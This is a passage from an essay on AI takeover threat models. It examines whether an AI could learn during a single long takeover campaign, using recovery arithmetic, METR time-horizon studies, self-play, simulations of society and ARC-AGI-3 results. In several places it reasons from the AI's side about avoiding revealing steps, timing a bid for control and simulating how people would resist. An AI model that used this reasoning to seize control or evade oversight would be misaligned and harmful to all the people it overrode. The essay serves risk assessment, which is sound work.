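Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a simple test environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and agents that explored everything.

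People get similar guidance from custom, as Tukanoan cooks do when they prepare manioc in the traditional way. But both proofs assume a safe adviser, and somebody had to find out what was safe. In human history, people often learned this because somebody else fell into the trap. Advice about similar tasks may help with a task that nobody has attempted, but nobody can be sure that it covers every trap.

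### An opponent who also learns

All the formulas for closing the gap assume that the same action keeps having the same effect, but an opponent can change that. Suppose the gap starts at 100 and an agent's first action has 0.7 of the expected effect. The opponent then learns enough to halve that fraction with each later action. The gap is 30 after the first action, then 19.5, 16.1, 14.7 and 14.0, and it never falls below about 13.4. Most of the agent's progress comes from its first action, before the opponent has learned anything.

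Caution helped when the agent's information came late, because half-sized corrections kept it away from the point of no return. Against this opponent, half-sized corrections leave the agent stuck with a gap of about 45. This comparison assumes that the opponent learns as much from small actions as from large ones. If it notices only large actions, small ones work better.

An opponent can also interfere with what the agent sees. A closed loop reduces the gap the agent measures, so if an opponent hides 20 units of the gap, the agent will stop 20 units short and believe it has finished. Or the opponent may learn the agent's correction rule and use it to lead the agent towards a trap.

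Some of the theory still applies after these changes. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about exploration covers an opponent who learns, provided a computer could in principle simulate the opponent, because the theorem allows environments whose rules change over time. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not cover such an opponent, because it assumes that the world's probabilities stay the same.

An agent can sometimes avoid losing badly to an opponent without having any model of it. DAgger builds on "no-regret" methods, which work even if an opponent chooses the problems. Over many rounds, their average result becomes at least about as good as that of repeating the single choice that looks best in hindsight. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one of the three moves, if played every round, would have broken even or better against the opponent's actual moves, so an agent with this guarantee will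 not lose much per round in the long run, however clever the opponent is. But the agent needs many rounds and must survive all of them. The guarantee also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. This omission is crucial if one hostile act puts the opponent permanently on guard.

The opponent also has to work in a feedback loop, usually with a crude model and late information. An opponent that responds to what the agent did several steps ago may overcorrect, or may act only after the damage is permanent. So a crude model can be good enough for the side that acts and learns faster. When the opponent with the halving response responds after every action, the agent never gets the gap below 13.4, but if that opponent needs five steps to make its first change, the agent will have reduced the gap to 0.24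 by then.

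## Adapting within one long takeover campaign

An agent that learns faster than its opponent can succeed with a crude model if it has time to use what it learns. A takeover campaign, which is a single attempt made of many steps over a long period, might provide that time. An AI could adjust each step based on the results of earlier ones, so it would get feedback during its only attempt. How much this helps depends on whether the early steps teach the AI what it needs to know for the last one.

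### What an AI could learn along the way

The steps of a campaign differ in what a failure costs:

- If a reversible step fails, the AI is roughly where it was before and can try something else. Most steps that look like ordinary work are reversible.
- A revealing step gives people evidence of what the AI is trying to do, even if the step succeeds. The AI can't take this evidence back.
- If the final step fails, the campaign is over, because people know what the AI wants and can still stop it.

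The AI also gets evidence about different parts of its world model at different times.

| What the AI has to predict | When it finds out | What a wrong guess costs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a piece of software works | Within minutes | A little time |
| Prices and demand | Within days or weeks | Money |
| How one person responds to an offer | Within days | One person's cooperation, and perhaps some suspicion |
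| How an institution responds to a small incident | When an incident happens | Closer scrutiny of later steps |
| How people respond together to an open bid for control | At the end | The campaign |

An AI that misjudges prices will lose some money and learn from it. A year into a campaign, its crude initial model of software, markets and individual people could have become a good one. But its model of how humanity would respond if united might not improve at all during the campaign.

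Even an AI that knows individuals well could mispredict how they will act as a group. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. The first person needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on, so all 100 end up joining. If the second person needed two others instead of one, only the first would join. An AI that made this small error about one person could therefore expect one person to resist when 100 will.

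The AI could also misjudge how risky a step is. The engineers who sent the last software update to Viking 1 thought it was routine. An AI might similarly reveal its aims through a step it considers harmless.

Early feedback can still help the AI decide when to stop. Suppose the final step has a 90% chance of success if people are divided and a 10% chance if they are united, and that both cases are equally likely. An AI that always goes ahead will succeed half the time. If it can judge from the earlier steps, with 80% accuracy, whether people are divided, and goes ahead only when they seem to be, it will succeed 74% of the time that it goes ahead.

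However, this assumes that people stay divided once the bid begins. Britain and the Soviet Union were deeply suspicious of each other until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Three weeks later, they signed an agreement to fight Germany together. Germany could not have learned from observing them before the invasion how they would respond to it.

### The fall of France

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that a war can be one-shot even though its battles are not. His example is the defeat of France in 1940. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because their generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the forest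 quickly, with enough air cover to protect them from French bombers. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the invasion began.

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance. The official has several arguments:

- French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times, and losing one fight will not lose the country. Yudkowsky replies that this is true of the fights but not of the war, just as it is true of a shoe company's designs but not of the company.
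- France will learn during the invasion, since German battalions will cross the border one after another. Yudkowsky answers that the invasion was gradual, but France still had no time to learn the lesson and rebuild its defences before the next battalion arrived.
- France has experience from the First World War. According to Yudkowsky, that experience was part of the problem, because it gave the generals confident beliefs that were wrong. They also ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes.

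He makes this argument about humanity's first critical try with superintelligence. One commenter replied that both sides accept that developers can learn from weaker AIs beforehand, but disagree about how much of that learning will carry over to the critical try. The commenter thinks the historical examples cannot settle this disagreement.

The same argument applies to an AI's campaign. The AI may be able to recover from failures in most of its steps and still fail permanently at the end. As in the example of Bob the mock dictator, low-stakes tests reveal little, because the AI could not learn how people would react to losing everything by watching how they react to small losses.

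But a one-shot plan can still work, as Germany's did. Germany could also choose when to attack, while France had to be ready all the time. An AI might be able to wait, practise more or abandon the plan, at least until its developers replaced it. People can also choose when to build a superintelligence, but each company worries that a competitor will build one first.

Another difference is who would be left after a failure. France was free again by the end of 1944 because its allies had kept fighting. If a superintelligence killed everyone, humanity would have no allies left to rescue it. An AI that failed might leave behind other AIs with the same aims, depending on how people responded. Those AIs could then try again, even if the first one could not.

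The AI would probably also find prediction easier than people would, because people have written so much about their own behaviour and would still be human when frightened. People would have to predict a new kind of mind, more capable than any they had tested.

Yudkowsky adds that good engineers succeed at one-shot projects partly by refusing the ones they don't understand well enough. An aerospace engineer asked to make a virus that makes people immortal, for example, would say no. An AI with equally good judgement might refuse to start a takeover campaign. The AIs that did start one would include those with a good plan and those that overestimated their plan.

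### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose that a campaign has n steps, each goes wrong with probability e, and the AI repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired error ends the campaign, the chance of getting through it is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 5% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 200 steps |
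|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

An AI that makes an error once in 20 steps is therefore almost certain to fail a long campaign if it can't repair any errors, and likely to succeed if it can repair nearly all of them. Repairing 90% of errors is as good as making 90% fewer. Halving the error rate without any repair raises the chance of getting through 100 steps to only 8%.

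Learning during the campaign also helps. An AI that repairs 90% of its errors has a 61% chance of getting through 100 steps if its error rate stays at 5% per step, but an 82% chance if that rate halves after every 20 steps.

These results assume that errors are independent. Errors often have a common cause, which can make success more or less likely. Suppose that 5% of AIs have a flaw that spoils every step and the rest make no errors. The average error rate is still 5% per step, but 95% of the AIs succeed without repairing anything.

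Correlation does more damage when the errors and the failed repairs come from the same gap in the AI's model. An AI has to notice an error to repair it, and it may check its work with the same wrong model it used to do the work. This is especially likely in the last steps, where the AI has the least experience. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of making an error at each of the first 95 steps and repairs 99% of those errors, but has a 20% chance of making an error at each of the last five and can repair none. An estimate based on the first 95 steps would put its initial chance of finishing the campaign at 95%, when the true figure was 31%.

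The calculation also assumes that people never become more careful. Suppose the AI can repair 99% of its errors at first, but each error makes people more watchful, even if the AI repairs it. Each error then doubles the share of later errors that the AI can't repair. That share rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on, so an eighth error would be certain to end the campaign. The AI's chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 95% to about 62%, and its chance of getting through 200 steps falls from 90% to about 10%.

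A longer campaign gives an AI more to learn from but also gives people more to notice. A shorter one attracts less attention, but it leaves less time to correct errors and comes closer to following a fixed plan without feedback. The best length for the AI would depend on whether it or its opponents learned more from each error. For example, if people saw the errors but didn't connect them, a long campaign could be safer for the AI than a short one.

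### Time horizons

No test measures an AI's ability to carry out a takeover, and nobody knows e or r for a takeover campaign. But researchers have tested AI agents on other long tasks, mostly in software, and the results give some idea of how often agents make mistakes and whether they recover.

The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes.

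*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

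AIs did much worse when METR tested their judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI planning a takeover would need good judgement about things it couldn't check until much later, so these results may be more relevant than the ones for software.

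The estimates also depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

Performance on real work may improve more slowly than performance on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI for real work, which was messier than the tests. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AIs could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

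### What the failure rate says about recovery

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If T is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/T)

The horizon works like a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also implies that an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks about a seventieth as long as its 50% horizon, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks about a seven-hundredth as long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each extra nine of reliability at a given task length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about a year.

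The best model Ord discussed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts about 19 minutes for the 80% horizon, which is within the margin of error. Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%.

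Ord took the constant rate as a sign that a task consists of many steps, all of which have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The part about recovery doesn't follow, because in the formula for a campaign, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors also has a constant chance of failure at each step, a tenth of what it would be without repairs. The half-life depends only on the product e(1 − r), so an agent that makes few errors and repairs none can have the same half-life as one that makes many and repairs most of them.

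In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim that the rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters a lot for very short and very long tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curves give:

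| Assumption | Length of task at 99% reliability | Chance of completing a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 35 minutes | 0.1% |
| AI agents' estimated k (0.6) | 2 minutes | 6% |
| Humans' estimated k (0.37) | 1.5 seconds | 20% |

The figure of 1.5 seconds is absurd, since people can do simple things reliably for much longer, and it is a reason not to rely on these curves far from the data. Ord makes a similar point about another curve, which fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives agents 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and these are the figures needed to judge whether an AI could safely get through a long campaign.

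Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the apparent decline in the failure rate may not be real. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 50% chance of stopping an agent in each hour and the other half have a 10% chance. Each task's rate stays the same, but the average failure rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 13% in the fifth, because the agents still going are mostly doing the easier tasks. Zhao proves that METR's usual curve can't distinguish this from real improvement during a task, however much data METR collects.

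Running the same task several times can help tell the two apart. Zhao applied a method based on this to METR's data. For five leading models on the older set of tasks, the results are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or declines during a task. On the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also lists assumptions that can't be checked with the data. For example, the method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths.

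The repeated runs also show that failures are far from independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model attempted a METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60%. Another analysis that Zhao cites measured how much shorter a task has to be for a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row, rather than just once. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, the task would have to be four times shorter. The measured figure was about 2.4.

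An AI that fails at a task will often fail again if it retries in the same way. Testing a step beforehand can help, because an AI that has succeeded at the step several times will probably succeed again, as long as nothing about the step has changed.

### Errors that breed errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a long plan when given the plan and all the knowledge they need. Each model received a list of five-letter words paired with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it got one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models could do the first step nearly perfectly, but even the best in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

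If a model succeeds at each step with a constant probability p, and one mistake is enough to fail, it has a 50% chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a big difference to how long a plan a model can carry out. But the models' accuracy didn't stay constant. It fell as the task went on, whereas people usually get better with practice.

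To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of each model's earlier answers. When they put more mistakes into the record, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. With a completely correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns, so length alone was not their main problem. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

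Models that reason before answering did not become less accurate after making mistakes. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reasoning models could also do far more steps in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six.

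This removes one reason to think that AIs would inevitably go wrong on long tasks, and newer models may do better still. But the reasoning models seem to have avoided the problem partly by not looking back at their earlier answers. That works in arithmetic, because a model can add up all the numbers again. In a takeover campaign, an earlier mistake would still have effects, for example if it had made people suspicious. Sinha and colleagues also counted a run as a failure after one mistake, even if the model later corrected it, so their horizons don't measure how well models recover from mistakes.

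### Random and consistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AIs that fail at long tasks fail consistently or at random. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same when the model tries again (such as always choosing the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes from one try to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 tries at each.

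The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short tries at the same problem, the long ones were more incoherent, though about equally successful, so the pattern was not only due to harder problems taking longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions.

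Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If so, a long campaign would be especially difficult, because an AI would have to stick to the same aim and plan over a very large number of actions.

However, error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but the total error falls from 20 to 4. An AI could become more incoherent by this measure and still be much more likely to finish a campaign. The tests also used problems with known right answers, so they provide little evidence of how consistently an AI would pursue an aim of its own.

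Random errors are easier to correct than consistent ones if the AI can try several times before it acts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An AI could do this with plans by writing many and comparing them. But Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for actions, because an agent usually can't return the world to its earlier state. So the method would help an AI only before it takes a step that reveals its takeover attempt.

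### Running a simulated business

A business simulation is more like a campaign than a set of separate problems, because early decisions affect what an agent can do later. One example is Vending-Bench, a February 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson that Sinha and colleagues mention as a realistic long task. Language models ran a simulated vending machine and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee.

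The better models made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. This is direct evidence that these models, which are now old, were bad at repairing their mistakes. The simulated customers and suppliers also had no reason to work out what the model was planning or to stop it.

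A better test of repair would have agents work for weeks on tasks where mistakes have lasting effects. Researchers could introduce errors at random points and count how many the agents fixed. They could then repeat the test with people watching for mistakes and changing the conditions whenever they noticed one. If an agent went wrong at 5% of steps and repaired 99% of its errors in the first version but 90% in the second, its chance of getting through 100 steps without leaving an error unrepaired would fall from about 95% to 61%.

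## Simulated practice and learning speed in AI agents

The simulated vending machine tested what agents could already do, but agents can also practise in simulations. Human trial and error was slow partly because each trial took real time, whereas a computer can run a simulated trial in a fraction of a second. If an AI could practise in a good enough copy of the world, computation might substitute for the thousands of years humans had. Otherwise it would have to learn quickly from a few real attempts.

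### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play, starting with only the rules and making random moves. It improved by repeating three steps:

1. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to guess which moves were promising and who was winning.
2. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, and the program played it.
3. After the game, the program adjusted the network so that its guesses came closer to the moves the search had chosen and to the final result.

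*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. The program then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days, played 29 million games and beat a stronger version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

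OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight and neither can see the whole map. By OpenAI's count, it played the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself in ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which made the task easier. But the result shows that self-play can work even with hidden information and an opponent, both of which a takeover would involve.

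Self-play worked in these games for three reasons. The rules were exact, so the practice game was the same as the real one. Losing had no lasting effect, because the programs could always start a new game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, each from an empty board. And the score was clear, so the programs' improvement could be measured without human judgment.

Even under these conditions, self-play can leave large gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by self-play and was much stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo failed to detect the danger. Kellin Pelrine,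 a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.

The Go program KataGo had played millions of games, but almost none against opponents who played like the one that beat it. An AI that practised a takeover against simulated opponents could have the same problem. It would become very good at beating those opponents, but it could infer little from its practice results about how it would do against different ones.

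### From simulation to the physical world

A robot's simulator is never exact, because real joints have friction, cameras have delays, and parts wear out. A program that trains in one simulator may learn to exploit its errors, for example by relying on a surface that grips better than any real one. The program then performs worse on a real robot, a drop engineers call the reality gap.

One way to narrow the gap is domain randomization. Engineers train the program in many simulations that differ in properties such as friction, weight and lighting. The program has to find behaviour that works in all of them, or work out from the first few moments which kind of world it is in. If the real world falls within the range of the simulations, it is one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated experience.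 The real hand completed 60% of its attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% when it needed 26.

The method depends on engineers choosing the right properties to vary and wide enough ranges. If each property has an independent 95% chance of falling within its range, the chance that all of them do is 60% for ten properties and 8% for 50. The method doesn't prepare an agent for differences in a property that nobody thought to vary, unless varying the others happens to help.

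A small amount of real data can make a large amount of simulated practice useful. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) flew a real drone, recorded how its flight differed from the simulation and added the differences to the simulator. Their program trained for about an hour on a workstation, then raced against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. But the researchers could fly the drone around the track beforehand, and doing so did not change the track.

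Newer systems also learn unevenly from simulated practice. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the company Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could save instructions for itself. It then attempted the tasks in scenes with different layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse, but none put any laundry in a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. The test measured how well practice carried over to new simulated scenes, not how well it would carry over to a real robot.

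### A simulator of society

A takeover would depend on people far more than on friction. The three conditions that made self-play work become harder to meet as the task moves from games to people:

| | Go | A robot | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact | Known physics, with uncertain details | Mostly unknown, and people can change them |
| Resets | Free | Free in simulation, slow in reality | Free in simulation, impossible in reality |
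| Score | The rules decide who won | Usually easy to measure | May be unclear for years |

A useful simulator would need to represent what people currently know and want, how they respond to events, and how they influence one another. Because of that influence, small errors about individuals can produce large errors about groups. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, a slight change in one person's willingness to join can determine whether 100 people riot. The simulator would also need to include other AIs and the organizations that monitor them.

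Testing such a simulator would be hard too. An AI could check its predictions against past wars and elections, but if it has read how they ended, accurate predictions may only reflect its memory of the outcomes. The fairest test is to predict events that happened after its training data ended.

Language models are the most obvious candidates for simulating people, because they are trained on so much human writing. They can predict some average results well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The correlation was just as high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data.

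Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an extra option. However, when Liu and Ding (2025) replaced some of the instructions with an order to always pick a particular option, Centaur still tended to give the answers people had given to the original task. Centaur may therefore have learned patterns in the experiments instead of how people respond to what they read.

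Predicting how a particular person will respond is harder than predicting the average response. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, so a twin's answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also differed from one another less than the people did. An AI that had to persuade one official could not rely on a model like this, even if it knew how officials respond on average.

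Language models also do poorly at simulating people in strategic situations. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Both get what they ask for, but a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more. Most people ask for 17 or 18, because they expect the other player to try to undercut them too. Most of the models tended to ask for 19 or 20. Nearly all the methods Gao and colleagues tried failed to reproduce the spread of human answers, and the failures varied unpredictably with the language of the instructions and the role the model played.

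Manning and Horton (2025) had more success in *General Social Agents*. They used human data from a few related games to choose instructions for their simulated players, then tested the players on 1,500 new games drawn at random from more than 880,000. The simulated players predicted people's first moves better than standard game theory or unmodified language models did. So a model can make useful predictions about situations nobody has studied if it has data from similar ones.

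How well this works depends on how similar the new situation is to the data. A new money game still has written rules and small stakes, but an open attempt by an AI to take control would differ from anything in the data in its stakes and its opponent. All these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may predict people better.

### Errors that computation can and cannot remove

More computation can help an AI correct mistakes about things that follow from what it already knows. The AI can find a winning move it missed, a pattern it overlooked in its data, or a more accurate solution to a known equation (though in chemistry the exact solution may take impossibly long to compute). It can also reduce the random error from running a simulation too few times.

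But computation can't supply information that the data lacks, as with the webcam frames of the falling apple. It can also make an AI more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose people have a 60% chance of uniting against an AI, but the AI's simulator is built with a 40% chance. If the AI runs the simulator 100 times, people will unite in about 40% of the runs, give or take 5 percentage points. A million runs narrow the margin to about 0.05 points. The extra runs remove almost all the random error, but they make the AI much more confident in the wrong figure.

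Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *SimBench*, which compares language models with people on 20 sets of questions and choices. The best model scored 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not improve their scores. Larger models scored higher, so some of the errors probably came from failing to absorb information already in the training data. Training better models on the same data would remove only errors of this kind, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error they account for.

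An AI would have to observe people to reduce the rest, so it also matters how quickly it can learn from a few observations of something unfamiliar.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, and ARC Prize reserves the other 110 for its own tests and competitions.

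Players need actions both to learn the rules and to carry out their plans, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. The benchmark therefore measures learning by counting actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and an AI completes it in a actions, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score for a game gives more weight to later levels. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking costs nothing, since only actions in the game count. This makes ARC-AGI-3 a direct test of whether computation can replace attempts.

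The human baseline is less clear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of about 500 members of the public and defines each level's baseline as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. But The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which would be much harder to match. People with no training could solve every game.

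The Decoder gave the best AI score at the launch as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores then rose quickly. The table separates results from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, from results with features that the companies designed for their own models. (A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.)

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the company's own features |
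|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists their higher scores but doesn't name the harness. Faisal attributes the higher scores of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra to the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably used it too.

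Because the formula squares efficiency, the rise in scores looks steeper than the improvement in learning. An AI that goes from taking four times as many actions as a human to taking twice as many doubles its efficiency, but its score on the level quadruples, from about 6% to 25%.

### Why the harness mattered so much

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. For GPT-6 Astra, this mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came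 from different harnesses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI had noticed this problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

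Much of the difference therefore came from forgetting. A model can learn a lot from each action and still play badly if it forgets most of that before the next one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter is arguably better for comparing AIs with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. An AI planning a takeover would probably use whatever memory was available, so the higher scores are more relevant here.

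With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AIs to still need more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for fighting and for moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra had built a small simulator from its observations and could plan inside it. The human players had no such tools, so the result reflects the model and its software together.

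These results are strong evidence that AIs don't always need far more attempts than people to learn something new. They also make it more plausible that an AI could build its own practice world from a few real observations, at least when the rules are simple enough to write down.

### Earlier practice with similar games

The models may have needed few actions partly because they had practised on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the test games.

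Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. But in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same kind of game, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained it.

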